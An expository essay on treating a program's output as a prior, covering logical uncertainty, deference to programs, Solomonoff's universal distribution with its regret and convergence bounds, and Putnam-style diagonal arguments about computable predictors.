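# Using the output of a program as a prior

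## Priors, programs and deference

In probability theory, a prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts from before it updates on any evidence. The agent usually knows these probabilities, but it can also specify them indirectly, by naming a computer program and adopting whatever probabilities the program outputs. If the program finishes in a second, this is just a roundabout way of writing the numbers down. But if the program needs more steps than any physical machine could carry out, or if the prior is defined in a way that no program can evaluate, the agent has an exact specification of its prior and still can't tell whether that prior makes rain tomorrow likely. Probability theorists, computer scientists and philosophers differ considerably on whether an agent in this position can sensibly use the output as its prior, and on what using it would mean while the output remains unknown.

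A probability distribution assigns each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. For a fair die, it assigns 1/6 to each face. An agent learns by conditioning. When it finds out that B is true, it replaces its old probability for A with the probability of A given B, written P(A | B), which is P(A and B) divided by P(B). Once the agent learns that the die has landed on an even number, its probability for a six goes from 1/6 to (1/6)/(1/2), or 1/3. *Priors as Mathematical Objects* points out that the prior and the updating rule are separate, and that learning needs both. For example, an agent whose prior gives every sequence of heads and tails the same probability can condition correctly on a hundred heads in a row and still give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss, because under that prior the earlier tosses carry no information about the later ones.

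A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow mechanically. A function is computable if some program, given any input, stops after finitely many steps with the right value. Some well-defined functions are not computable. The standard example is the halting problem: no program can correctly determine, for every given program, whether that program will ever stop.

A program can specify a distribution by printing the probabilities or by turning coin flips into outcomes with the right probabilities. *An application of computable distributions* notes that such a sampling procedure completely characterises a computable distribution. It also mentions a result by Ackerman and colleagues that conditioning a computable distribution can be about as hard as solving the halting problem. So an agent that has a program for its prior doesn't automatically have one for its updated beliefs.

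A distribution is distinct from its description, which is the program or definition that specifies it. A one-line program that prints 0.9 and a program that outputs 0.9 after a trillion steps describe the same distribution. An agent can know a description in full without knowing which distribution it specifies.

### Knowing a program without knowing its output

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs can still be unsure of its output for either of two reasons. The input may come from a coin toss they didn't see. This is empirical uncertainty, and they can remove it only by looking at the coin. Or they may not have had time to work out what the algorithm does, for example if it computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd.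 This is logical uncertainty, which concerns what follows from what they already know, and they can remove it just by thinking.

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens with the 10^100th decimal digit of pi. Most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10. That seems right, even though the digit is fixed, nobody has proved that the digits of pi are spread evenly in the long run, and nobody has the computing power to check. Mathematicians use probabilities like this all the time. Yuan notes that, before any divisibility tests, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a case with more at stake, in which an agent facing an unfamiliar program, such as an opponent in a game, needs some degree of confidence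 about what the program will do before any proof is available.

Schwarz cautions in *Logical omniscience* that these cases don't show, without further argument, that people give some necessary truths a credence below 1. "Credence" is a theoretical term, and we observe only people saying that they don't know the 12th digit of pi, complaining that their change is wrong after miscounting it, or making a stupid move at chess. What follows needs only a thin reading of the word, on which an agent has credence 0.5 in a claim about a digit if it regards an even-odds bet on that claim as fair.

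Standard probability theory does not allow that credence. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Since "1 + 1 = 2" has probability 1, so does φ. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives φ probability 0. A perfect Bayesian (an agent that obeys the laws of probability and updates by conditioning) is therefore already certain whether the digit is a 7, without having calculated anything. This assumption is called logical omniscience, and Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

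Yuan reaches the same conclusion using models, the structures in which a mathematical theory's axioms hold. A coherent assignment of probabilities to the theory's statements amounts to a distribution over its models. A provable statement holds in every model, so it gets probability 1. This leaves uncertainty only about statements that the axioms don't settle, and the axioms do settle the digits of pi.

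Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that this problem is not limited to bets on digits but can arise whenever an agent conditions on evidence, and they seem to be right. The agent needs to know how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence. That probability is a consequence of the hypothesis, and the agent may not have worked it out, as Bloom and Demski also note in *Logical Uncertainty*. An agent could know the true physics of its universe and the exact starting conditions, and still have only a rough idea of what they predict.

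An obvious repair is to drop the requirement that B be at least as probable as A until the agent has proved that A implies B. Ian Hacking proposed a relaxation along these lines in 1967. It permits logical uncertainty, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that it leaves open which probability an agent should assign before the proof arrives. Any repair is also limited by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Demski and Garrabrant explain that, by this theorem, no computable distribution can be consistent with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich theory, so an agent must choose between an uncomputable distribution and one that is inconsistent somewhere.

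### The pi-digit coin

Take a short program that computes the 10^100th binary digit of pi. If the digit is 1, the program prints "heads has probability 0.9". If the digit is 0, it prints "heads has probability 0.2". Someone then tosses a coin twice, and the tosses are independent given the printed value, so that if the program prints 0.9, two heads have probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Anyone who reads the program can see exactly how it works. It would also stop eventually, so its output is computable in the strict sense; there is just no prospect of anyone waiting for it. (The universal distribution, a weighted mixture of the predictions of all programs, is a harder case, since no program computes it exactly.)

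An agent defers to the program if it lets its own probabilities follow what it expects the program to output. Write C for the agent's own credence and q for a distribution the program might output. The deference equation is:

C(A | the program outputs q) = q(A)

Conditional on the program outputting q, the agent assigns every event A the probability that q assigns to it. For example, conditional on the program printing 0.9 for heads, the agent's credence in heads is 0.9.

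Equations of this shape are common in epistemology. Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, introduces them with David Lewis's Principal Principle, under which an agent that supposes the objective chance of A to be n should give A credence n, absent an extraordinary form of evidence. Gallow distinguishes a local form, in which the agent supposes only that the expert's probability for A is n, from a global form, in which it supposes the expert's entire distribution. The deference equation above is global. Gallow proves that the two forms are equivalent except for one peculiar family of experts, so the difference rarely matters. It doesn't matter for the pi-digit coin, because the two possible outputs assign different probabilities to every event in the two tosses, apart from the certain and the impossible. The program's probability for any one such event therefore determines the whole distribution.

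The agent doesn't know which distribution the program would output. So it averages over the candidates, weighting each by its credence that the program outputs it:

C(A) = Σ C(output = q) × q(A), summed over every q the program might output

This follows from the deference equation together with the ordinary rule that the probability of A is the sum of its probabilities across an exhaustive set of cases. With credence 0.5 in each digit:

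C(heads) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

Note that 0.55 is a number the program could never print. It also depends on what the agent thinks about pi. If the agent's credence that the digit is 1 were p, its credence in heads would be 0.2 + 0.7p, which runs from 0.2 to 0.9. The same averaging works for both tosses together:

| Two tosses | If the digit is 1 | If the digit is 0 | Agent's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
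| heads, heads | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.425 |
| heads, tails | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.125 |
| tails, heads | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.125 |
| tails, tails | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.325 |

The last column is a proper distribution in which the unknown digit of pi links the tosses, so for the deferring agent one toss is evidence about both the other toss and the digit. The agent assigns probability 0.425 to two heads, whereas a coin with a fixed 0.55 chance of heads would land heads twice with probability 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30.

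One can fairly object to the 0.5s because the agent treats both digits as possible when one of them is logically impossible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls it a fallacy to treat the outputs of deterministic computations as random events. It also cites Good's "dynamic probabilities", estimates that an agent makes under a time limit, which cannot obey the standard axioms of probability. This objection is correct for arithmetic as a whole, as the argument about φ shows. The example avoids the problem because C covers only eight cases, two digits times four results of the tosses, and obeys every axiom over those eight. The problem arises when someone extends C to the axioms and theorems that fix the digit. Demski and Garrabrant leave room for such a limited prior, since they think that a Bayesian prior over mathematics captures mathematical intuition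 badly unless one restricts its domain and chooses it with care.

The 0.5 itself doesn't come from the eight cases, though. Its best justification is probably an idea that Garrabrant and colleagues trace back at least to Leonard Savage in 1967: if an agent knows nothing bearing on a logical claim, it should assign it a probability equal to the rate at which similar claims are true. About half of the computed binary digits of pi are ones. This doesn't prove anything, and an agent with a method of predicting remote digits that takes little compute should use that instead.

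### Running, estimating and ignoring

An agent can run a program like this, estimate its output, or ignore it. Running the program leaves the agent with 0.9 or 0.2 and no logical uncertainty, while estimating the output leaves it with 0.55. Both agents defer to the program, but the one that runs it is better off. Suppose someone offers an even-odds bet of one dollar on either side of the first toss. The estimating agent bets on heads and expects to gain 55 − 45 = 10 cents. If it could run the program first, it would bet on heads after a 0.9, expecting 80 cents, and on tails after a 0.2, expecting 60 cents. Before the run, these average 70 cents. Knowing the digit is therefore worth 60 cents to the agent, and it should pay for the computation if the price is lower than that. For the 10^100th digit, however, the computation isn't feasible at any price.

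Ignoring the program is harder to spot from outside. An agent that has never heard of the program might also give heads 0.55, because of how other coins have behaved. But its conditional credences differ from those of an agent that defers to the program. If both learn that the digit is 1, the deferring agent moves to 0.9 and the ignoring agent stays at 0.55. Even if nobody learns the digit, their bets can differ. An ignoring agent that treats the tosses as independent gives two heads a probability of about 0.30, while the deferring agent gives it 0.425.

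Views about programs that are too hard to run fall roughly into five groups. The first takes the universal distribution as an ideal, which real agents should approximate as well as they can. The second replies that an uncomputable prior cannot guide anyone. The third treats the program as an expert and defers to it as one would to a person. The difficulty is that many experts are what *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls modest, meaning that they are less than certain that they deserve deference. The fourth holds that a program earns trust by its record of prediction. This view draws on the theory of logical inductors, which are computable processes that assign probabilities to logical sentences and that no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit. The fifth holds that an agent should trust a program only as far as it understands how the program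 works. The five groups disagree about whether trust attaches to a distribution or to the description that picks it out, what happens when the program's output depends on the agent that trusts it, and whether an agent should fix its prior before or after it learns logical facts, such as digits of pi.

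## The universal distribution as an ideal to approximate

The strongest claim among the five views is that an agent should start from the universal distribution even though no program can compute it. Ray Solomonoff proposed this distribution in 1960. Leonid Levin made it rigorous about ten years later, and Marcus Hutter has since extended its main theorem. A predictor that uses the universal distribution provably does almost as well as any computable predictor, on any data. Solomonoff maintained that the distribution's incomputability is no obstacle to using it.

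Suppose an unknown process prints one hundred 1s in a row. A fair coin would produce this string with probability 2^-100, or about 10^-30, the same as for any other string of a hundred bits. But a simple mechanism that prints 1s is a much more likely explanation than a coin. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, write that Laplace made this observation in about 1800 but lacked the tools to quantify it. Solomonoff quantified it using the length of computer programs.

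### Random bits as programs

In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Solomonoff describes a machine with three tapes. It reads bits from a one-way input tape, works on a second tape, and writes bits to a one-way output tape. The machine is universal, so with suitable input it can imitate any other machine. If each input bit is chosen by tossing a fair coin, the machine may print a few bits and stop, print forever, or run forever without printing anything. The universal distribution assigns each string x the probability that the output begins with x.

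Any particular input of n bits comes up with probability 2^-n, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. To avoid counting the same input twice, Solomonoff counts only the minimal codes for x, which are inputs that make the output begin with x and would no longer do so without their last bit. Writing M for the universal distribution:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every minimal code p for x

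No minimal code for x is the beginning of another one, so the sum can't exceed 1. For example, a machine could have only four programs: 0, 10, 110 and 111. Every run of coin tosses begins with exactly one of them, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to 1.

Suppose the reference machine (the universal computer whose programs we measure) has a 20-bit program that prints 1s forever. Then M gives the hundred 1s a probability of at least 2^-20, or about one in a million, which is about 10^24 times the probability the coin gives them. A string without any pattern has no program much shorter than itself, so M can't give it a much higher probability than the coin does.

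To predict the next bit, the agent compares the two ways in which x could continue:

probability that 1 follows x = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

Here x1 is the string x with a 1 added at the end. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* offers one reason to expect the world to resemble the output of a random program. It assumes that something computes our world and, since we don't know what, treats the world as the output of program code drawn uniformly at random. A preference for simple hypotheses then follows without being assumed separately.

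### The same distribution as a mixture

One can also split the random draw into two stages, the first selecting a hypothesis and the second generating data from it. At the start of its input, the universal machine reads a code for the machine it is going to imitate. It passes the remaining random bits to the imitated machine, which uses them as its own coin tosses. If we group the programs by the machine they imitate, the sum becomes:

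M(x) = Σ w(i) × μi(x), summed over every machine i

Here μi(x) is the probability that machine i, running on random bits, prints something that begins with x, and w(i) is 2^(−length of the code for machine i). So M is a weighted average of the predictions of every machine, including any that simulate reasoners with goals of their own. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents a theorem that the two constructions yield exactly the same class of distributions, provided that the weights are computable.

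A mixture of two predictors shows how such an average learns. The first predictor has weight 1/4 and always gives a 1 probability 1. The second has weight 3/4 and treats each bit as a fair coin flip. The mixture's probability for a 1 on the first bit is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8. Each new bit multiplies a predictor's weight by the probability that the predictor gave to that bit. After five 1s in a row, the weights are 1/4 and 3/128, a ratio of 32 to 3, and the mixture gives a sixth 1 a probability of 67/70, or about 0.96. A single 0 would reduce the first predictor's weight to 0, where it would stay.

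No program can list exactly the machines that never get stuck, although it would be tidier to average only over those. The reason is easiest to see with functions on whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that always return a value, as f1, f2, f3 and so on. Define g(n) as fn(n) + 1. Then g is computable and always returns a value, but it differs from each fn at n, so it is missing from the list. A program can easily list all programs, including those that get stuck, by writing out every possible set of instructions in order. The argument about g doesn't apply to this list, since fn(n) may have no value to add 1 to.

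Levin's framework therefore lets in the machines that get stuck, and the price is that some probability goes missing. If a machine prints 0110 and then nothing more, its weight counts towards 0110 but towards neither 01100 nor 01101. So the components satisfy only an inequality:

μ(x0) + μ(x1) ≤ μ(x)

The universal distribution M belongs to the class of all semimeasures that a program can approach from below. Hutter and colleagues discuss a closely related version of M for finite strings, for which three definitions agree up to a constant factor: the chance that a random program prints the string, the largest semimeasure that a program can approach from below, and 2 to the power of minus the length of the string's shortest program. They note that mathematicians usually take this sort of agreement as a sign that an object is important. The agreement is suggestive, but it isn't by itself a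 reason to bet according to M.

### Dominance and the regret bound

The reason to bet by M comes from a property with a one-line proof. All the terms in the sum for M(x) are zero or more, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

M(x) ≥ w(i) × μi(x), for every machine i and every string x

Mixture dominance means that, for each component of the mixture, the universal distribution M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the component gives it. The fraction doesn't shrink as the string grows.

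To turn this into a statement about prediction, we need a way to score predictors. Under the log loss, a predictor that gave probability p to the bit that occurred pays −log2 p. A prediction of 1/2 costs 1 bit, a prediction of 1/4 for what then happens costs 2 bits, and correct certainty costs nothing. Since the probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, and logarithms turn products into sums, a predictor's total loss on x is −log2 of the probability it gives to x as a whole. M's regret against predictor i is its extra loss on the same data. Following Sterkenburg, we get:

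regret = −log2 M(x) − (−log2 μi(x)) = −log2 [M(x) / μi(x)] ≤ −log2 w(i)

The last step follows from dominance. A predictor with a 10-bit program has weight 2^-10, so M's total log loss never exceeds that predictor's by more than 10 bits, however many predictions they make. If the predictor gets every bit right with certainty, M can give the bit that occurs a probability of 1/2 or less at most ten times, since each such prediction adds at least 1 bit to M's loss. In the small mixture above, the predictor that always predicts a 1 has weight 1/4, so the mixture's total loss on an unbroken run of 1s is at most 2 bits. After five 1s, the mixture has lost 1.87 bits and the fair coin has lost 5.

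The proof assumes nothing about where the data come from. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) calls a method universally reliable if it does well whatever process generates the data, and universally optimal if it never does much worse than any other method, whatever the data. The regret bound is a guarantee of optimality. It resembles Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which holds that we can't show that induction will succeed but may be able to show that it succeeds if any method does. For the regret bound, "any method" means any computable predictor, which includes every method a statistician could actually carry out, even if nature isn't computable.

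The bound also limits how much an agent loses by using M instead of a computable prior that it favours but cannot justify to others. The loss is at most the number of bits needed to write that prior as a program. *A General System for Machine Learning*, the introduction to a reprint of Solomonoff's 1964 paper, sums up his achievement as a single universal distribution that can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions.

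Sterkenburg reports that, despite M's small regret, its predictions can fail to converge on a sequence where a rival's predictions do. The proof that M's regret is small uses only the fact that every w(i) is positive, so any other positive weights with a sum of 1 or less would also work, with different constants. Sterkenburg concludes that the provable merit of M comes from dominance, and he doubts that its preference for short programs adds anything. A defender of Solomonoff can reply that the weights decide how large the constants are, and a guarantee of 10 bits is far more useful than one of 10,000. This is a good reply, but it is limited because which programs are short depends on the machine.

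### Changing the reference machine

Suppose that two agents use different reference machines, U and V, and that U has a 100-bit program that makes it imitate V. Such a program is an interpreter. Put it in front of any program for V and the result is a program for U that is 100 bits longer and has the same output. It follows that:

M_U(x) ≥ 2^-100 × M_V(x)

Taking logarithms as before shows that the agent with machine U loses at most 100 bits more in total than the agent with machine V, on any data. A rival with a 10-bit program on V can then beat the agent with machine U by at most 110 bits. Kolmogorov, who arrived at similar ideas independently, thought this removed the arbitrariness. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* quotes him describing the resulting measure of complexity as "almost invariant", since replacing one method with another adds only a bounded term.

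The bound is more reassuring when there is more data. Over a hundred bits of data, a predictor that gives every bit a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 100 bits. So even if the agent with machine V predicted all hundred perfectly, the bound would allow the agent with machine U to do no better than guessing. Over a million bits of data, the same 100-bit difference in loss averages a ten-thousandth of a bit per prediction. The figure of 100 also applies only to one pair of machines. Sterkenburg points out that if we fix the string first and then choose the machines, the ratio between the two probabilities can be anything.

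Solomonoff came to regard the prior's dependence on the choice of machine as an advantage. He grants that this choice can change the results considerably when samples are small (*Algorithmic Probability*, 2009). He long considered this a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine, but when he thought he had found one, he realised he had no use for it. Prediction always needs some information from before the data, and the agent can supply it through the machine's language, for example by making familiar concepts short to write. He compares a physician who diagnoses strictly by the book with one who also draws on experience with patients. He would rather be treated by the second, although as a lawyer he would rather defend the first physician's decisions in court.

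In his lecture *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, Solomonoff goes further and calls it a half truth that one universal distribution serves for all problems. It will eventually work for all of them, but for most the errors will shrink very slowly, and good predictions usually require a different machine for each field. This position is sensible and answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it gives up much of what the word "universal" seemed to imply. An agent that adopts "the" universal distribution still has to choose one from a family of priors.

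### Convergence to the truth

The regret bound compares M's predictions with those of other predictors, whereas Solomonoff's convergence theorem, published in 1978, compares them with the true probabilities. The theorem therefore assumes that the data come from a computable measure μ, meaning that some program can calculate the true probability of each next bit, given the bits so far, to any desired accuracy. The process may still be random. A fair coin satisfies the assumption, and so does a process that always produces 010101..., for which the true probabilities are all 0 or 1.

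Write K for the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on the reference machine. The theorem is:

expected sum over all n of (M's probability that bit n is 1 − the true probability)² ≤ K × (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.35 K

It follows from the regret bound and Pinsker's inequality. For a single bit, the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities is at most (ln 2)/2 times the predictor's average extra loss compared with predicting the true probability. Over the whole sequence, M's average extra loss is at most K bits, so the squared differences add up to at most K × (ln 2)/2.

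For a source with a 10-bit program, the expected total squared error is below 3.5. Each prediction that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such predictions over an infinite sequence is less than 350. A reference machine that needs the 100-bit interpreter raises this bound to a little over 3,800. Solomonoff infers that the squared error must shrink faster than 1/n, because the sum of 1/n grows without limit. Hutter and colleagues say only that it typically does so if the errors are smooth enough. This qualification is needed because large errors could recur at longer and longer intervals without pushing the total over the limit.

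In his lecture, Solomonoff recalls that at first he couldn't prove that his distribution predicted well. In 1968 a journal asked him to review a paper by David Willis, who had made Solomonoff's system exact and shown that the average ratio of the true probability to the estimated one approached 1. Individual estimates could still be badly wrong, and Solomonoff strengthened the result to a bound on the squared errors. Hutter later extended it to data with more than two symbols and to many other ways of scoring predictions.

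Sterkenburg thinks that treating the condition as no restriction commits one to something like the thesis that nature is computable, which is hard to assess. The theorem doesn't cover a coin whose chance of heads is an uncomputable number, but the regret bound shows why this failure is harmless. Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(h + t + 2) after h heads and t tails, is computable and learns any fixed bias, and M's total loss never exceeds the rule's by more than a constant. More generally, the case for M doesn't depend on the world being computable. If the world isn't computable, M may predict badly, but the regret bound rules out any computable predictor doing much better.

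### Approximation from below

To calculate M(x), an agent would have to find every program whose output begins with x. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything and others never print anything, and because of the halting problem, no general method can tell them apart. The agent can instead run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add a program's weight to the total for x once its output begins with x. The total never falls, because later steps can't undo earlier output, and it converges to M(x) as the number of steps grows. This property is called lower semicomputability. However, the agent can't tell at any step how far the total is below M(x).

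The miniature machine shows what this does to predictions. Let each of its four programs predict the next bit:

- Program 0, with weight 1/2, predicts 0 after 10 steps.
- Program 10, with weight 1/4, predicts 1 after 5 steps.
- Program 110, with weight 1/8, predicts 1 after 1,000 steps.
- Program 111, with weight 1/8, never answers.

The agent divides the total weight of the programs that have predicted 1 by the total weight of all the programs that have answered. It can also calculate how far the result could move if the programs still running all predicted 0 or all predicted 1.

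| Steps run | Weight on 0 | Weight on 1 | Weight still running | Estimated probability of 1 | Values still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.25 to 1 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/7 | 0.375 to 0.5 |

The weights on 0 and 1 only increase, but the probability of 1 falls from 1 to 1/3 and then rises to 3/7, because it is a ratio of quantities that grow at different times. The agent has reached 3/7, or about 0.43, after 1,000 steps, but it can't know that this is the true value. As long as it can't rule out that program 111 will answer, it knows only that the final value lies between 0.375 and 0.5, and running the programs longer will never narrow this range.

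Running the programs for longer can even make the estimate worse. If program 111 in the example instead predicts 0 after a million steps, the true value becomes 3/8. The estimate after 10 steps is then off by about 0.042, and the estimate after 1,000 steps by about 0.054. Sterkenburg reports that M's probabilities for whole strings are lower semicomputable, but that its predictions of the next bit are only limit-computable, which means that the estimates eventually settle but a later one need not be more accurate than an earlier one.

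With a real universal machine, the range of possible values is usually too wide to be useful. Suppose the programs that the agent has found to fit its data have a combined weight of 2^-30, while programs with a combined weight of 2^-10 are still running and might yet fit. The undecided programs outweigh those known to fit by a factor of about a million. If they all fit the data and agreed on the next bit, they would almost entirely determine the prediction, so the range runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

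In the pi-digit coin example, an agent that stops the run and uses the current ratio is not quite deferring to M, because it treats every program that has not yet made a prediction as one that never will. A deferring agent would average over what it expects those programs to do. Suppose a deferring agent in the original example has read the code of program 111 and is 90 percent confident, mistakenly, that the program will predict 1, and otherwise expects it to make no prediction. Its credence in 1 after 1,000 steps would be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3/7, or about 0.49, while the truncated run gives 0.43. The truncated run happens to be right here, but only because it ignores the agent's mistaken opinion. Solomonoff advises using truncated runs.

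### Solomonoff's defence of approximations

In his 2009 chapter, Solomonoff says that during a search for regularities we can't usefully estimate how close we are to finding the most important ones. He nevertheless calls the incomputability "of a very benign kind" and says it in no way inhibits good prediction. According to him, practical prediction requires an estimate of how well the current approximation will do on new problems, a method of searching for good models, and a quick way of comparing them. He thinks people rarely need to know how far the approximation is from the ideal.

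He makes the estimate by cross-validation, which means fitting a model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. He makes the comparison by adding a model's length in bits to −log2 of the probability it gives to the data, and prefers the model with the smallest total. For a hundred bits that alternate between 0 and 1, a 10-bit program that predicts the alternation perfectly scores 10 + 0 = 10, while a 3-bit program for a fair coin scores 3 + 100 = 103. The first model therefore gets 2^93 times the weight of the second, and the agent can work this out without knowing anything about the programs it hasn't tried. The agent has limited time to make a prediction, so its task is to find a set of models whose total weight is as large as possible.

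Solomonoff also compares approximating the universal distribution to approximating the square root of 2 with fractions, which people did long before mathematicians understood that number properly. He concedes, though, that they could calculate how far off a given fraction was. He considers the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through many cities, a closer comparison. With enough cities, nobody can find the shortest route or tell how much longer the best known route is, but anyone can measure two routes and take the shorter. Solomonoff claims that we likewise always know when one approximation to the universal distribution is better than another, and by how much.

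This claim is true of total weight, where more is always closer to the ideal, but not of predictions. In the altered example, the run of 1,000 steps found more weight than the run of 10 steps but gave a worse probability. The comparison with routes is also imperfect, because a short route is good whether or not it is close to the shortest one, whereas an approximation to M isn't good simply because it includes a lot of weight. This is presumably why Solomonoff also needs cross-validation. But cross-validation would test any other predictor in the same way, and the results would be the reason to trust a predictor that passes.

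The regret bound gives a stronger argument for approximations, because its proof works for every mixture, including a finite one that a computer can run. Suppose an agent mixes only the models it has found that answer in time, and leaves their weights as they were. If the 10-bit rival is among them, the agent loses to it by at most 10 bits. A better search extends the guarantee to more rivals and removes none, so on this reading, approximating M has a definite meaning even when the distance to M is unknown.

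The guarantee never extends to every computable rival, though. Solomonoff shows that for any computable predictor there is a simple sequence on which it always does badly, constructed by making each next bit the one the predictor considers less likely. (Hilary Putnam had used a similar argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic in 1963.) For Solomonoff, this settles the matter in favour of the uncomputable ideal, because a method that is certain to find every describable regularity eventually has to be uncomputable. In his lecture he therefore calls its incomputability "not a Bug but a Feature". It also means that scientists can never be sure they have reached a final theory, which he describes as a source of joy. But his construction applies equally to every computable approximation of the ideal, and the philosopher Sven Neth uses the gap between the ideal and its approximations to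 pose a dilemma for Solomonoff's followers.

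## The case that an uncomputable prior cannot guide anyone

A prior can guide an agent only through predictions the agent can make. Sceptics about the universal distribution M can accept its regret bound and convergence theorem as mathematics. They object that the bound holds against every computable rival, and the theorem for every computable source, only because M is uncomputable, so any predictor an agent could run instead must lack both guarantees. Their central argument is the one Putnam used against Carnap's inductive logic, which sought a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis.

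### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam set two conditions for a universal method of prediction. It should eventually pick up any pattern that a program could generate, since human scientists would. It should also be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it. No method meets both conditions. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one bit at a time by computing the predictor's probabilities at each step and writing down a bit to which it gives 0.5 or less. A program can carry out this procedure, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above 0.5, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step.

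We can defeat Laplace's rule by always writing the bit it considers less likely, and writing 0 when there is a tie. The rule starts by giving 0 and 1 the same probability, so we write 0. It then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so we write 1. The next bit is a tie again, so we write 0, and then the rule gives 1 a probability of 2/5, so we write 1. The result is the obvious pattern 010101..., yet the rule never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2. After four bits, it has given the string a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 2/5 = 1/30, worse than the 1/16 from guessing. An agent could add a second predictor that looks for alternation, but the mixture is also computable, so the same method produces a new sequence that defeats it.

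One of Putnam's examples was a law by which red things occupy the prime-numbered positions in a series. Sterkenburg recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Carnap was unmoved and replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. Carnap would consider only laws on which each observation depends on a fixed number of observations just before it. Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could establish the prime-number law if it were true, and he seems right. Still, several later respondents also chose to promise less, as Carnap had.

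Putnam believed ordinary science escapes the argument. Suppose people keep proposing hypotheses, and a scientist always predicts with the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, the scientist will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg objects that this compares a general framework with a specific method. A Bayesian who can add hypotheses as people think of them has the same advantage, while a scientist who takes proposals from a fixed program will fail to predict some diagonal sequence. So the argument applies to every fixed computable method, Bayesian or not.

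### From computable predictors to M

If we require only that a program can approach a prior from below, rather than compute it, then it seems one predictor can be universal and still count as a method. Levin's semimeasures meet this weaker requirement, and M is one of them and dominates them all. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* credits Cole Wyeth with an argument that M has the best possible prediction bound among priors of this kind.

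Agents predict with ratios of M's probabilities for whole strings, rather than with the probabilities themselves, and Sterkenburg shows by a second diagonal argument that no program can approach these ratios from below. If a program could, it could be used to build a computable sequence that M fails to learn. Putnam's recipe wouldn't work as it stands, because rising estimates can confirm that a probability is above 0.5 but never that it is below. Sterkenburg instead writes 1s until the estimates show that M gives the next 1 a probability above 0.5. This must happen eventually, because M learns every computable sequence, including an unbroken run of 1s. He then writes a 0, returns to writing 1s until the estimate again passes 0.5, writes another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet M would give 1 a probability above 0.5 at each of infinitely many 0s, which contradicts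 the fact that M learns every computable sequence.

Relaxing the standard again to admit all limit-computable predictors doesn't help. Sterkenburg notes that Putnam's original argument works at that level if the recipe may consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program stops. Together, the two diagonal arguments also rule out a universal predictor at every higher level of computability.

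Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, had already located M and its variants among these levels:

| Quantity | Where it falls | What an agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| M's probability for a whole string | lower semicomputable, not computable | produce estimates that only rise |
| M's probability for what comes next | limit-computable, not lower semicomputable | produce estimates that settle eventually |
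| normalised M, for whole strings or what comes next | limit-computable, not lower semicomputable | produce estimates that settle eventually |
| M without the programs that stop printing | not limit-computable on some reference machines | nothing reliable without a halting oracle |

One proof that M isn't computable combines Putnam's recipe with dominance. If M were computable, some program would generate the diagonal sequence against it. If that program had a weight of 2^-1000 in the mixture, dominance would keep M's probability for the sequence at 2^-1000 or more. But each step at least halves that probability, so after 1,001 steps it would be 2^-1001 or less, which is a contradiction.

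The difficulty in the last row of the table comes from leaving out the programs that stop printing, although this seems the natural way to recover M's missing probability. To leave out a program that has printed 50 bits, an agent must know that the program will never print another. Leike and Hutter construct programs that each print a short string, then work through an infinite list of searches, printing a 0 each time one succeeds. Even an agent that may revise its guesses as often as it likes can be unable to work out whether such a program prints forever. Normalising M, which means rescaling its probabilities for 0 and 1 so that they add up to 1, avoids this problem, and the result predicts just as well as M.

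Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal must at least be limit-computable, because an ordinary machine can't approximate anything beyond that level. M's predictions barely meet this requirement.

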